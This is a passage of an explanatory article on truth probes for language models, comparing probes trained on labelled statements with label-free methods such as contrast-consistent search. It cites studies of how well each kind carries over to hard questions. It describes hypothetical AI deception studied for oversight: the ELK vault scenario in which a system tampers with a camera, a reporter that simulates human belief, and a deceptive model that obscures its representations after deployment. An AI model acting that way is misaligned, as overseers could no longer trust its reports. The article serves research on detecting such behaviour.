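# Do truth probes trained on labelled statements make label-free methods unnecessary?

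## Truth probes and how they are trained with and without labels

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the internal activity of a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build them because a model can represent the right answer to a question internally and still write a wrong one. A reliable probe would let people find the internal answer without relying on what the model writes.

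*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The researchers then sampled 1,000 answers from the model. "Volvo Buses" never appeared, and the only correct answer was "Volvo". But a probe on the model's activations scored both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong candidate. The researchers ran the same comparison on three models, with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For 7.2% of the questions on average, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, but the probe ranked the correct answer first when the researchers added it to the list.

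In that study, people could tell that the probe was right because anyone can look up who built a bus. It is harder to judge a probe when nobody can check the answer, such as whether a plan too complicated for any person to follow has a hidden flaw. Two kinds of probe might help with such questions. A supervised probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, and its users hope that what it learned carries over to statements nobody can label. A label-free method (many papers say "unsupervised") searches the activations, without using such labels, for a feature that behaves as truth should, for instance by taking opposite values on a statement and its negation. Label-free methods look redundant if supervised probes carry over well enough, but they may still be needed if human labels introduce human mistakes or are unavailable for questions beyond human knowledge.

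### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. In models that write text from left to right, a token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Only the last token's activations can therefore reflect the whole statement, and most truth probes use these.

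A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. With h for the activation, w for the weights and b for a constant, the score is w·h + b. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that serves as a probability. The weights w define a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and true statements should lie further along it than false ones. Researchers call it a truth direction. They keep the probe simple because a large classifier might compute the answer from other information in the activations, which a weighted sum has little capacity to do.

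Recent models still show a gap between their activations and their answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how well six base models judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Base models have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that makes an assistant. Linear probes separated true from false at or near the maximum score in every model, but several of the models made poor use of the same information when answering. The further training repaired those answers, so the gap is not a fixed property of language models.

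Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers in the middle layers of models that went on to write wrong ones. They used three decoding methods because reasonable methods disagree about which facts are available. They also trained a control version of one decoder on randomized labels, to see how much the decoder could achieve by itself. They avoid saying that such a model "knows" the answer. Their results are about what a named decoder can recover, which is a weaker claim than one about belief. Results from truth probes can reasonably be read the same way.

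### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the standard statement of the worry about answers that people cannot check. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the system's internal computation would have to reflect the tampering to predict that footage correctly. The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple scenes that they can label with confidence, but two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A "direct translator" translates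 the system's internal representation of the vault into human terms, and so answers truthfully. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who watched the footage would believe. The two give different answers on exactly the scenes that would fool a person. On scenes that people label correctly, their answers and training loss are identical, so the data cannot favour either. Where people have labelled a scene wrongly, the human simulator fits the label better.

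*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A truth probe is about the simplest reporter one could build for this task, and the same ambiguity applies to it. A probe that fits human labels may have learned to detect either the truth of statements or a human-belief feature, an internal feature that tracks what people would say is true.

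### Training a probe with labels

Training a supervised truth probe starts with plain factual statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, generated theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "x is larger than y" and "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Each template yields true statements and false ones, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and the labels come from a list of facts. For the false city statements, Marks and Tegmark drew countries in proportion to how often each appears in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be false than any other. Otherwise a probe could score well by reacting to the country's name.

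Next, the researchers run each statement through the model and record an activation. Marks and Tegmark recorded it at the full stop ending the statement, a position they chose by experiment. They ran the model on a true statement and a false one, swapped a single activation between the two runs, and measured how much the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" changed. Swaps at the end of the statement had a large effect in some layers, and Marks and Tegmark chose layer 15 for LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues instead fitted a separate probe at every layer, because they found that truth becomes readable at different depths for different tasks.

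The researchers then subtract the average activation of the dataset from every recorded activation, so that the data sit around the origin, and fit a direction. Logistic regression does this by adjusting the weights step by step until σ(w·h) comes as close as possible to 1 on the true statements and to 0 on the false ones. The alternative needs no optimization at all:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Here μ(true) and μ(false) are the mean activations of the true and false statements, so θ is the vector from μ(false) to μ(true). The probe classifies a new statement as true if its centred activation has a positive projection on θ.

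Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference in means to logistic regression, although it is cruder, because it avoids a distortion in the direction that logistic regression finds. Suppose the activations also vary with a second feature that is unrelated to truth in the dataset, and its direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt its own direction to cancel the interference. This helps it classify the statements in that dataset, but the tilted direction is no longer the one along which the model represents truth. The difference in means does not have this tilt. When the new statements come from the same dataset, Marks and Tegmark correct for interference by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹. They leave this correction out on other datasets.

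They checked the argument by adding each probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish words and measuring how far its answers moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For probes trained on the city statements, the difference in means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression only 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. At least in smaller models, two probes can be similarly accurate without having found the same thing.

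### Training a probe without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known label-free method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Christiano and colleagues had wanted a solution to the latent knowledge problem that would hold in the worst case, but Burns and colleagues studied a similar problem empirically, using the models of the day. They started from the idea that truth obeys logical rules that few other features in a model are likely to obey.

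CCS begins with contrast pairs, which are two versions of one input that give opposite answers, so that one is true and the other false. From the question "Are cats mammals?" the researcher makes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". Nobody has to label which is right, but the researcher does have to supply the question and two answers that exclude each other. Marks and Tegmark, who also tried CCS, paired each statement with its negation.

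The two texts in a pair differ in their last word, "Yes" or "No", and in whether they are true. A search for whatever separates them could easily find the last word instead of truth. Burns and colleagues therefore normalize the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's average activation from every activation in that group. Both groups then have the same mean, and the last word no longer splits the data into two clusters.

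A linear probe with a sigmoid then assigns each half a probability of being true, p+ for the "Yes" text and p− for the "No" text. CCS adjusts the probe's weights to make the sum of two terms small, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))²

confidence loss = min(p+, p−)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. But it is also zero for a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. The confidence loss penalizes that probe, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The confidence loss is not enough on its own either, since it is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for everything.

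If a probe outputs p+ = 0.9 and p− = 0.2 for a pair, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Other outputs for the same pair compare as follows.

| p+ | p− | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
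| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Burns and colleagues repeat the search from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that also requires no labels. They answer a question by averaging the probe's two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is correct, ½(p+ + (1 − p−)). For the pair above, this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

In the last row of the table, swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the average to 0.15, so the answer becomes "No". Because the loss is the same whichever half of the pair gets the high probability, CCS can sort answers into two groups but does not show which group is the true one. This limitation is called the sign ambiguity. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both assignments against the correct answers of the test set and reported the better one. This takes one bit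 of information from the labels and means that a reported accuracy can never fall below 50%. They also describe a way to settle the sign without labels, in principle. If two statements fall into different groups, exactly one of them is true, so the claim that both are true must be false and the claim that at least one is true must be true. The probe's placement of these compound claims then shows which group is the true one, provided the model handles "and" and "or" correctly.

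A simpler label-free method uses the same pairs without the loss function. After the separate normalization, the researcher subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in every pair and runs principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If truth is the main thing that still distinguishes the halves, the first principal component should be a truth direction, with pairs whose true answer is "Yes" on one side of zero and pairs whose true answer is "No" on the other. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method still doesn't identify which side is which. Burns and colleagues found this method nearly as accurate as CCS, which suggests that much of CCS's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. The method depends on truth being a salient feature, one that accounts for much of the variation in the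 activations.

Supervised and label-free probes can only find a direction that already exists in the model's activations. Burns and colleagues note that CCS relies on a direction that a supervised probe could find if someone had the labels. For such a direction to exist, the model must be able to judge whether a statement is true and must do so while reading it. The two kinds of probe differ in how they choose among the available directions.

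### Scores and tests

Many studies measure probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. If a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between "true" and "false". Values far below 0.5 are also informative. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and in some early layers these probes had AUROCs close to 0 on the negated versions, which means they separated true from false almost perfectly but scored the false statements higher. If it has not been settled which end of a label-free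 probe's scale means "true", an AUROC of 0.05 indicates as good a direction as one of 0.95.

Gekhman and colleagues used a metric closely related to AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. The Volvo question had two correct and four wrong candidates, which makes eight correct-wrong pairs. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, and the model's own probability of writing each answer did so in three. A probe may classify single statements well because it detects the model's uncertainty, and it can label a doubtful answer wrong even if the model has no trace of the right one. Comparing answers to the same question guards against mistaking this for knowledge of the right answer.

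A probe's accuracy means little unless we know which statements it was trained and tested on. The easiest test uses held-out statements of the same kind. Poulis and colleagues, for example, fitted a probe on 1,116 statements about cities and tested it on 478 more from the same template. Success on such a test shows that the activations contain something that correlates with truth in that template, but it need not be truth itself. Testing on different topics or sentence forms rules out many of these coincidental correlations. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers and tested them on Spanish vocabulary, where a feature specific to numbers would not help.

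Tests on harder questions raise the difficulty and keep the subject the same. Poulis and colleagues moved from single facts about cities to claims like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and from 37 + 15 = 52 to equations with three operations. The facts stay equally familiar while the number of steps grows. These questions are harder for a small language model, but a person with an atlas or a calculator can label all of them. For latent knowledge, the relevant kind of easy-to-hard generalization means training a probe on questions people can label reliably and relying on it for questions they cannot. Experiments like this one can only approximate that, because scoring the probe requires labels for the hard questions.

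Studies also differ in what they count as true. Most work on truth directions is about whether a statement the model reads is true, whoever wrote it, while other work is about whether an answer the model writes is correct. Marks and Tegmark limit themselves to declarative statements, and by their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also set aside whether a reply follows instructions. A model told to answer incorrectly may comply by writing "Paris is in Egypt", which is false. Gekhman and colleagues instead trained their probe on correct and incorrect answers that the model itself had produced to the same question. CCS has elements of both. The model reads a finished text, but the text is often a question with an answer attached, which is why Marks and Tegmark class some of Burns and colleagues' prompts as question answering. A probe that detects false statements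 in what a model reads may therefore miss errors in what the same model writes.

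## The case that labels on easy statements are enough

In 2023 Peter Hase, then a research intern at the Allen Institute for AI, was reading Burns and colleagues' work on CCS with two co-workers. CCS addresses problems for which nobody has labels, and their first thought was that researchers nearly always have labels for something. "It's not like we don't have any labeled data," Hase recalled in an interview with Filan (2024), *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. People lack labels for the problems they most want solved, but they have plenty of labelled claims about easier ones.

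### From easy labels to hard questions

The case for easy labels rests on the claim that a large enough model represents truth along one direction, or nearly so, whether a statement is about geography, arithmetic or medicine. People can label easy statements in some of these subjects almost without error, and a probe trained on those labels should find the shared direction. The probe can then score statements that people could not have judged, as long as the model correctly represents whether those statements are true.

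Training a model to predict text may lead it to develop a single direction that represents truth across subjects. In almost every subject, whether a claim is true affects what people write next, so one feature for truth could improve predictions in all of them. This is only a guess about training, so the argument depends on experiments that look for the direction.

A few hundred easy labels can be enough to train a probe with thousands of weights, because they only need to distinguish between features that the model already computes. Suppose a model represents whether a sentence is true, whether it is probable and whether it contains the word "not". If truth is the only one of these that matches the labels, the probe will learn to detect truth, even if every statement is trivial.

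Keeping the probe linear also narrows the problem that Christiano and colleagues raised. Their human simulator computes what a person would believe, which a weighted sum cannot do by itself. A linear probe can only use a human-belief feature that the model has already computed. However, easy labels would fit such a feature as well as they fit truth.

CCS and PCA depend on truth being a salient feature of the model's activations. A probe trained on labels can find a direction that accounts for little of the variation, and the labels also show which end of it means "true". So if truth is prominent enough for a label-free method to find, a probe trained on a few hundred labelled statements will probably find it too. A label-free method would usually succeed where easy labels fail only if those labels led the probe to the wrong feature.

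### Transfer from numbers to Spanish

The original evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who wanted to know whether a model has a single representation of truth across subjects and sentence forms. They chose statements that their models almost certainly understood. Each of their curated datasets follows one template, and the templates differ between datasets. Besides the statements about cities and Spanish words, they wrote 1,980 statements that one number is larger than another and 1,980 that one is smaller. They negated the city and Spanish statements by inserting "not", and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or" to make another 3,000. For messier tests, they used three uncurated datasets from earlier research: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 claims that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, and 31,960 assorted facts such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish."

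The curated labels depend little on human judgement, although Marks, who speaks Spanish, went through the translations by hand and deleted ambiguous words. Labelling is much harder when people have to judge, as the GPT-3 claims show. Marks and Tegmark kept only the claims on which the labellers agreed, but "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is still labelled true.

"The Geometry of Truth" examines LLaMA-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Plots of the activations changed with model size. In the 7-billion model, number comparisons clustered by surface details such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true comparisons separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated along a common direction.

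Marks and Tegmark suggest that reversals like the one in the middle model come from a second feature, which is correlated with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in another. For example, a feature for close association is high for the true statement "The city of Beijing is in China", because "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and it may also be high for the false statement "The city of Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on statements without "not" could rely on this feature, but adding negated statements to the training data prevents that.

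They tested this by training some probes on one dataset and others on that dataset together with its opposites. Adding opposites improved transfer. For the city statements, most of the gain was on negated Spanish statements, so the probe had mainly learned to handle "not". The number comparisons are stronger evidence, because adding "smaller than" to "larger than" improved accuracy on datasets that resemble neither. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison classified the Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy.

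A probe that had found a feature for probable text could reach the same accuracy. Among the Spanish translations, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gives the text, so the 95% result alone cannot rule this out. Negated statements are a better test because the most probable ending can make them false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation between truth and probability is −0.89 for negated Spanish statements and −0.63 for negated city statements. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 texts with no factual claim to judge, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Those probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The models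 therefore represent something relevant to truth beyond how plausible a text is.

CCS transferred about as well as the supervised probes in these experiments. The figure of more than 95% holds for logistic regression, the difference in means and CCS, and in the smallest model CCS did better than the difference in means. CCS used no labels, though it did have the researchers' neatly matched pairs of opposite statements. The experiments are good evidence for a shared direction in large models, but they give no reason to think that labels are a better way of finding it.

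### Changing the model's answers

Marks and Tegmark's test of whether a model uses a direction also ran in reverse. Besides adding each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish statements, they subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. Their measure of how far the answers moved is the normalized indirect effect:

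NIE = (PD\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

PD is the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over statements. PD⁺ is its value for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones, and PD\* for false ones after the researchers add the direction. If these are 0.6, −0.6 and 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The reverse test swaps true and false in the formula.

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
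|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger and smaller | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
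| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the largest model, every direction learned from true and false statements moved the answers more than halfway, including those learned from statements about numbers. The 13-billion-parameter model gives weaker support. Its probes trained on statements about numbers classified Spanish statements almost perfectly, but adding their directions to false ones had an effect of only 0.07 to 0.26. The difference-in-means direction for probable text had an effect of 0.70, although it makes a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because truth and probability are closely linked in the Spanish statements, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer.

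They also say that, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements, they cannot tell whether their probes detect that a statement is "true", "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### What later models show about the shared direction

Later work supports the idea that models develop the shared direction as they become more capable. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements also work on negated ones, across six topics. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, where the choice of probe made little difference. Transfer also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues saw the reversed scores on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 of their model, while the same kind of probe transferred well in the middle layers.

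In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but these probes were close to chance when the model gave a wrong answer to please a user. A single probe trained on all the data together did well on every part of it. That model therefore has a general truth direction, but training on labelled plain facts does not reliably find it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one set of ordinary questions often fail even on another such set. The argument from easy labels still holds if people can also label easy examples of the other kinds, but it then requires a broader set of labels than Marks and Tegmark's results suggested.

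Ying and colleagues also repeated the test of adding directions to activations. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while the general direction slightly reduced performance. A model may carry a general truth feature that has little effect on its answers. A probe can still read such a feature, but the interventions on LLaMA-2 are now weak evidence that models rely on it.

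### Easy training data for hard questions

Marks and Tegmark changed the subject and kept every statement easy. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, changed the difficulty. They divided question sets into easy and hard parts, pretended to have labels only for the easy part, and tested on the hard part. They used four sets:

- ARC, science questions from US school grades 3 to 8
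- high-school and college questions in science, mathematics and computing from MMLU, a large exam benchmark
- StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems in words

Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty, because people can mean different things by "hard". Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the cognitive skill required, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of the question and the answer. The seventh is how badly smaller models do on the question. The hardest questions often differed from one measure to another, but Llama-2-70B, their main model, was generally less accurate on questions that were harder by any of the measures.

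They used three training methods: putting eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt, training a small set of added weights on 160 questions, or fitting a linear probe to 160 questions. The probe reads the model's activation at the end of the question followed by one possible answer, and gives that answer a score. It does this for each answer and chooses the one with the highest score. This is close to a truth probe, although it only compares answers to the same question.

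To compare easy and hard training data, they measured what is usually called the performance gap recovered (PGR), under the name "supervision gap recovered":

PGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, with no training, and after training on hard questions. If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, the PGR is 8/10, or 80%.

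With solved examples in the prompt, the PGR was 96% to 100% on ARC, depending on the measure of difficulty. It was 97% on MMLU, 79% on GSM8K and 72% on StrategyQA. The margin of error is 10 percentage points for ARC by school grade, but 59 for MMLU and 93 for StrategyQA. The MMLU figure could be as low as 38%, and the StrategyQA result is compatible with no recovery at all. The margins are wide partly because the gaps are small, so a small error changes the ratio a lot. On all the MMLU questions together, the model scored 48% with no examples, 57% with ten examples and 53% with the linear probe. On ARC, where the estimates are most reliable, the model already scored 86% without any examples.

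Hase and colleagues call their result robust across training methods, but that claim needs more caution for truth probes. They single out prompting and the added weights as having a high PGR across datasets, but not the linear probe. The PGR also fell as the difficulty gap between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade science examples in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones.

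Hase and colleagues suggest that the transfer happens because the model already learned the hard material during pretraining. A few easy examples then prompt it to use that knowledge, perhaps by getting it to answer from an internal representation of truth like the one Marks and Tegmark described. They tested part of this explanation with trivial examples, such as how many legs a dog has. Hase told Filan that these produced roughly half of the benefit of the easy examples. He attributes the rest to cues about the subject, because the model can also infer from easy biology questions that it is doing biology. These results come from prompting, but if the same is true of probes, labels on easy statements from the relevant subject will be more useful than labels on statements about cities and numbers.

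### Clean labels and noisy ones

The other half of the paper deals with labelling errors. Experts make more mistakes on hard questions. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts get 90% of questions right on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They trained linear probes on MMLU questions after corrupting some of the labels, with an error rate twice as high for hard questions as for easy ones. Once the rates reached 10% for easy questions and 20% for hard ones, the probe trained on easy questions did better on hard test questions than the probe trained on hard ones. Easy questions are also cheaper to label. When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy labels gave the better probe more often than not.

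Labelling only statements that people rarely get wrong is a good reply to the objection that labels contain human errors. It does not show that labels beat label-free methods. The only comparison without labels that Hase and colleagues made was with the untrained model answering questions directly, and they did not test CCS or any other label-free probe.

### Two later tests of easy training data

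Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged the main result. They used a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, to rate each question from the answers of thousands of language models. They sorted the questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and sometimes made a model worse at distant ones.

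The result is limited evidence against easy labels because the difficulty scores had little relation to what people find hard. Whether a label is available depends on difficulty for people, which Hase and colleagues mostly measured. Kordi and colleagues also retrained whole models, which can change a model's behaviour far more than reading its activations does. Still, a probe can only detect what its model has computed, and the model may not have computed answers to questions that are hard for models.

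Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe only on Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" statements and applied it to much harder material, including sequences of computer commands that might be malicious. In one set of tests, either 99% or 100% of the unlabelled command sequences available for training were safe. The number probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, and no other method exceeded 0.75. It had an advantage because it was not trained on those sequences, so their imbalance could not harm it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored only 0.67. Across all their tests, Canavan and colleagues found no method reliable, with or without labels.

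### What would make label-free methods unnecessary

If easy labels work for most of the questions people now want to ask, label-free methods become less urgent. There is considerable, though not conclusive, evidence that they do for large models and ordinary factual questions. But every test question in these studies had an answer that someone already knew. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems. In the interview, Hase said the results are promising for tasks that a model probably learned from its training text, but that the model may have no knowledge to draw out for tasks that are new to everyone.

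Labels on easy statements would make label-free methods unnecessary only if the direction a probe learns from them also tracked truth on questions the labellers cannot answer, in the model people want to examine. The direction would also have to track truth where truth and common belief differ, which cannot be tested with Marks and Tegmark's data. Finally, consistency would have to add nothing to the labels, so that training a probe on both made it no more accurate and checking a supervised probe for consistency caught no errors that people had missed.

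A result in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) counts against this view. The paper introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), a label-free method that searches for the set of labels that is most logically consistent and most mutually predictable under a model. One of its tests was to guess the gender of a blog's author, which language models do far better than people. Prompting a model with weak human labels did not bring out its full ability. Defenders of easy labels can answer that these were poor labels for a hard task, and that their argument is about good labels on easier cases. To support that answer, they would need to train on blogs whose authors' gender is obvious to any reader, test on the rest, and match ICM's performance.

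## The case that labels cannot reach what people do not know

Collin Burns, one of the inventors of CCS, accompanied the paper with an essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022). It considers GPT-n, a distant successor to GPT-3 that knows far more than the people who would label statements for it. Suppose its developers train it on news articles and their publication dates until it can predict future articles very well. It would then, in an important sense, understand the world better than anyone who reads its output. Burns wrote that nobody knew how to recover such a model's beliefs, even in principle.

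### The limits of human judgement

The obvious approach is to have people rate the model's statements and train it to write statements they believe. Burns describes two ways this could go wrong. The model may learn to make only claims that people can assess, so that most of what it has learned beyond what they can assess stays hidden. Or it may make false claims that people accept because they cannot tell that the claims are false.

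Burns and colleagues describe the same mismatch in other kinds of training. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and a chatbot trained to hold people's attention may write compelling falsehoods. In each case the training objective rewards something other than truth, so Burns and colleagues expect that larger models alone will not solve the problem. They offer CCS as a proof of concept that researchers may not need an external source of truth.

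This argument works best against methods that need labels on the hard questions themselves. Training a probe on easy statements, such as facts about cities, does not require anyone to judge GPT-n's forecasts. In the discussion under his essay, Burns said he was mainly pushing back against methods that rely heavily on human feedback. His case against easy labels has to rest instead on the difficulty of knowing whether the probe still works on questions people cannot answer.

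### Evidence from questions people can answer

A supervised probe has to generalize from questions that people can label to questions that they can't, but CCS treats both kinds the same way. Burns argues that for a label-free method there need be no fundamental difference between human-level and superhuman models, so success with human-level models is some evidence that the method will work with superhuman ones. Researchers can include questions that people can't label in the training data, since CCS doesn't need the answers. For this reason, Burns cares less than most researchers about how well a CCS probe does on questions it wasn't trained on.

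He also defines "unsupervised" strictly. A pretrained model can answer questions without any labels, but its answers are essentially predictions of what people would write, so CCS does not use them. Burns and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. These did not mislead most models, but they lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

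The argument is weaker if the model treats the two kinds of question differently, which it may do even if CCS does not. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and Burns himself guesses that current models have only a feature for roughly what a human would say is true. A superhuman model might have that feature and another for what the model itself believes. If he is right, CCS has so far succeeded in models that lack the second feature, so those successes are little evidence about which feature it would find in a model with both.

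The questions a probe faces in use may also differ from its training questions in ways unrelated to human ability. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that label-free methods are most useful where nobody has correct answers to check them against. Their example is a probe that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Such a probe could do well on school mathematics but fail at its real task, and nobody might notice until the failure caused a disaster. A probe trained on easy labels could fail in the same way.

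### Whether a model represents truths that nobody knows

Burns worries that GPT-n could resemble MuZero, a game-playing system whose superhuman concepts have no connection to language. GPT-n might similarly represent a great many facts without ever computing whether English sentences about them are true.

Burns answers this worry with a thought experiment in which a prompt lists very hard questions, each followed by a correct answer that the model knows but no person does. A good predictor of text should continue with more correct answers. To do so, it has to recognize that the earlier answers are correct, because that shows what kind of author it is imitating. It would therefore represent whether statements are true even when no person knows. Nobody could write this prompt, but Burns thinks a simpler one might be enough if it gave the model some evidence that a truthful, superhuman author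 wrote the text. Changes to the training might also work. The model would only have to consider whether the sentence is true, without saying what it believes.

A commenter who also worked on eliciting latent knowledge accepted the first step but doubted that the representation would be simple. If a model understands things that people don't, the commenter found it less clear why a single direction should encode whether an English sentence about them is true. The commenter still thought Burns's hypothesis was more likely than not to hold, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put the probability at about 75% to 80%, mostly because he expected that researchers could modify the model to make the hypothesis true. These numbers are personal judgements, and the experiments in the CCS paper provide no evidence for or against them.

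The same commenter argued that if a model represents truth as a single direction, a supervised probe that favours simple solutions should find it too, because reading off the truth is much simpler than almost any way of cheating. How simply models represent truth would then matter much more than whether a probe uses labels. Burns agreed that methods such as clustering need a simple representation, but he hoped to list enough properties of truth that nothing else would have all of them. He did not expect human oversight to help much with that. Such a list would give label-free methods an advantage of their own, but only if researchers can find properties more distinctive than consistency under negation.

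Burns also assumes that GPT-n does not try to obscure its own representations. Another commenter worried about a deceptive model whose activations, after deployment, reflect only what a person would believe. A probe trained on such a model, with or without labels, could recover only what a person would believe.

### Four hypotheses about finding a model's beliefs

Suppose that GPT-n does represent whether superhuman statements are true. If its developers still train it to predict human text, it will presumably have a human-belief feature as well. CCS could find that feature instead, because people who believe a statement generally reject its negation. Burns thinks this is likely to happen by default. His plan for getting past it depends on four hypotheses:

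1. GPT-n consistently represents only a few "truth-like" features, meaning features that are logically consistent in the way truth is.
2. Researchers can find all of them with something like CCS.
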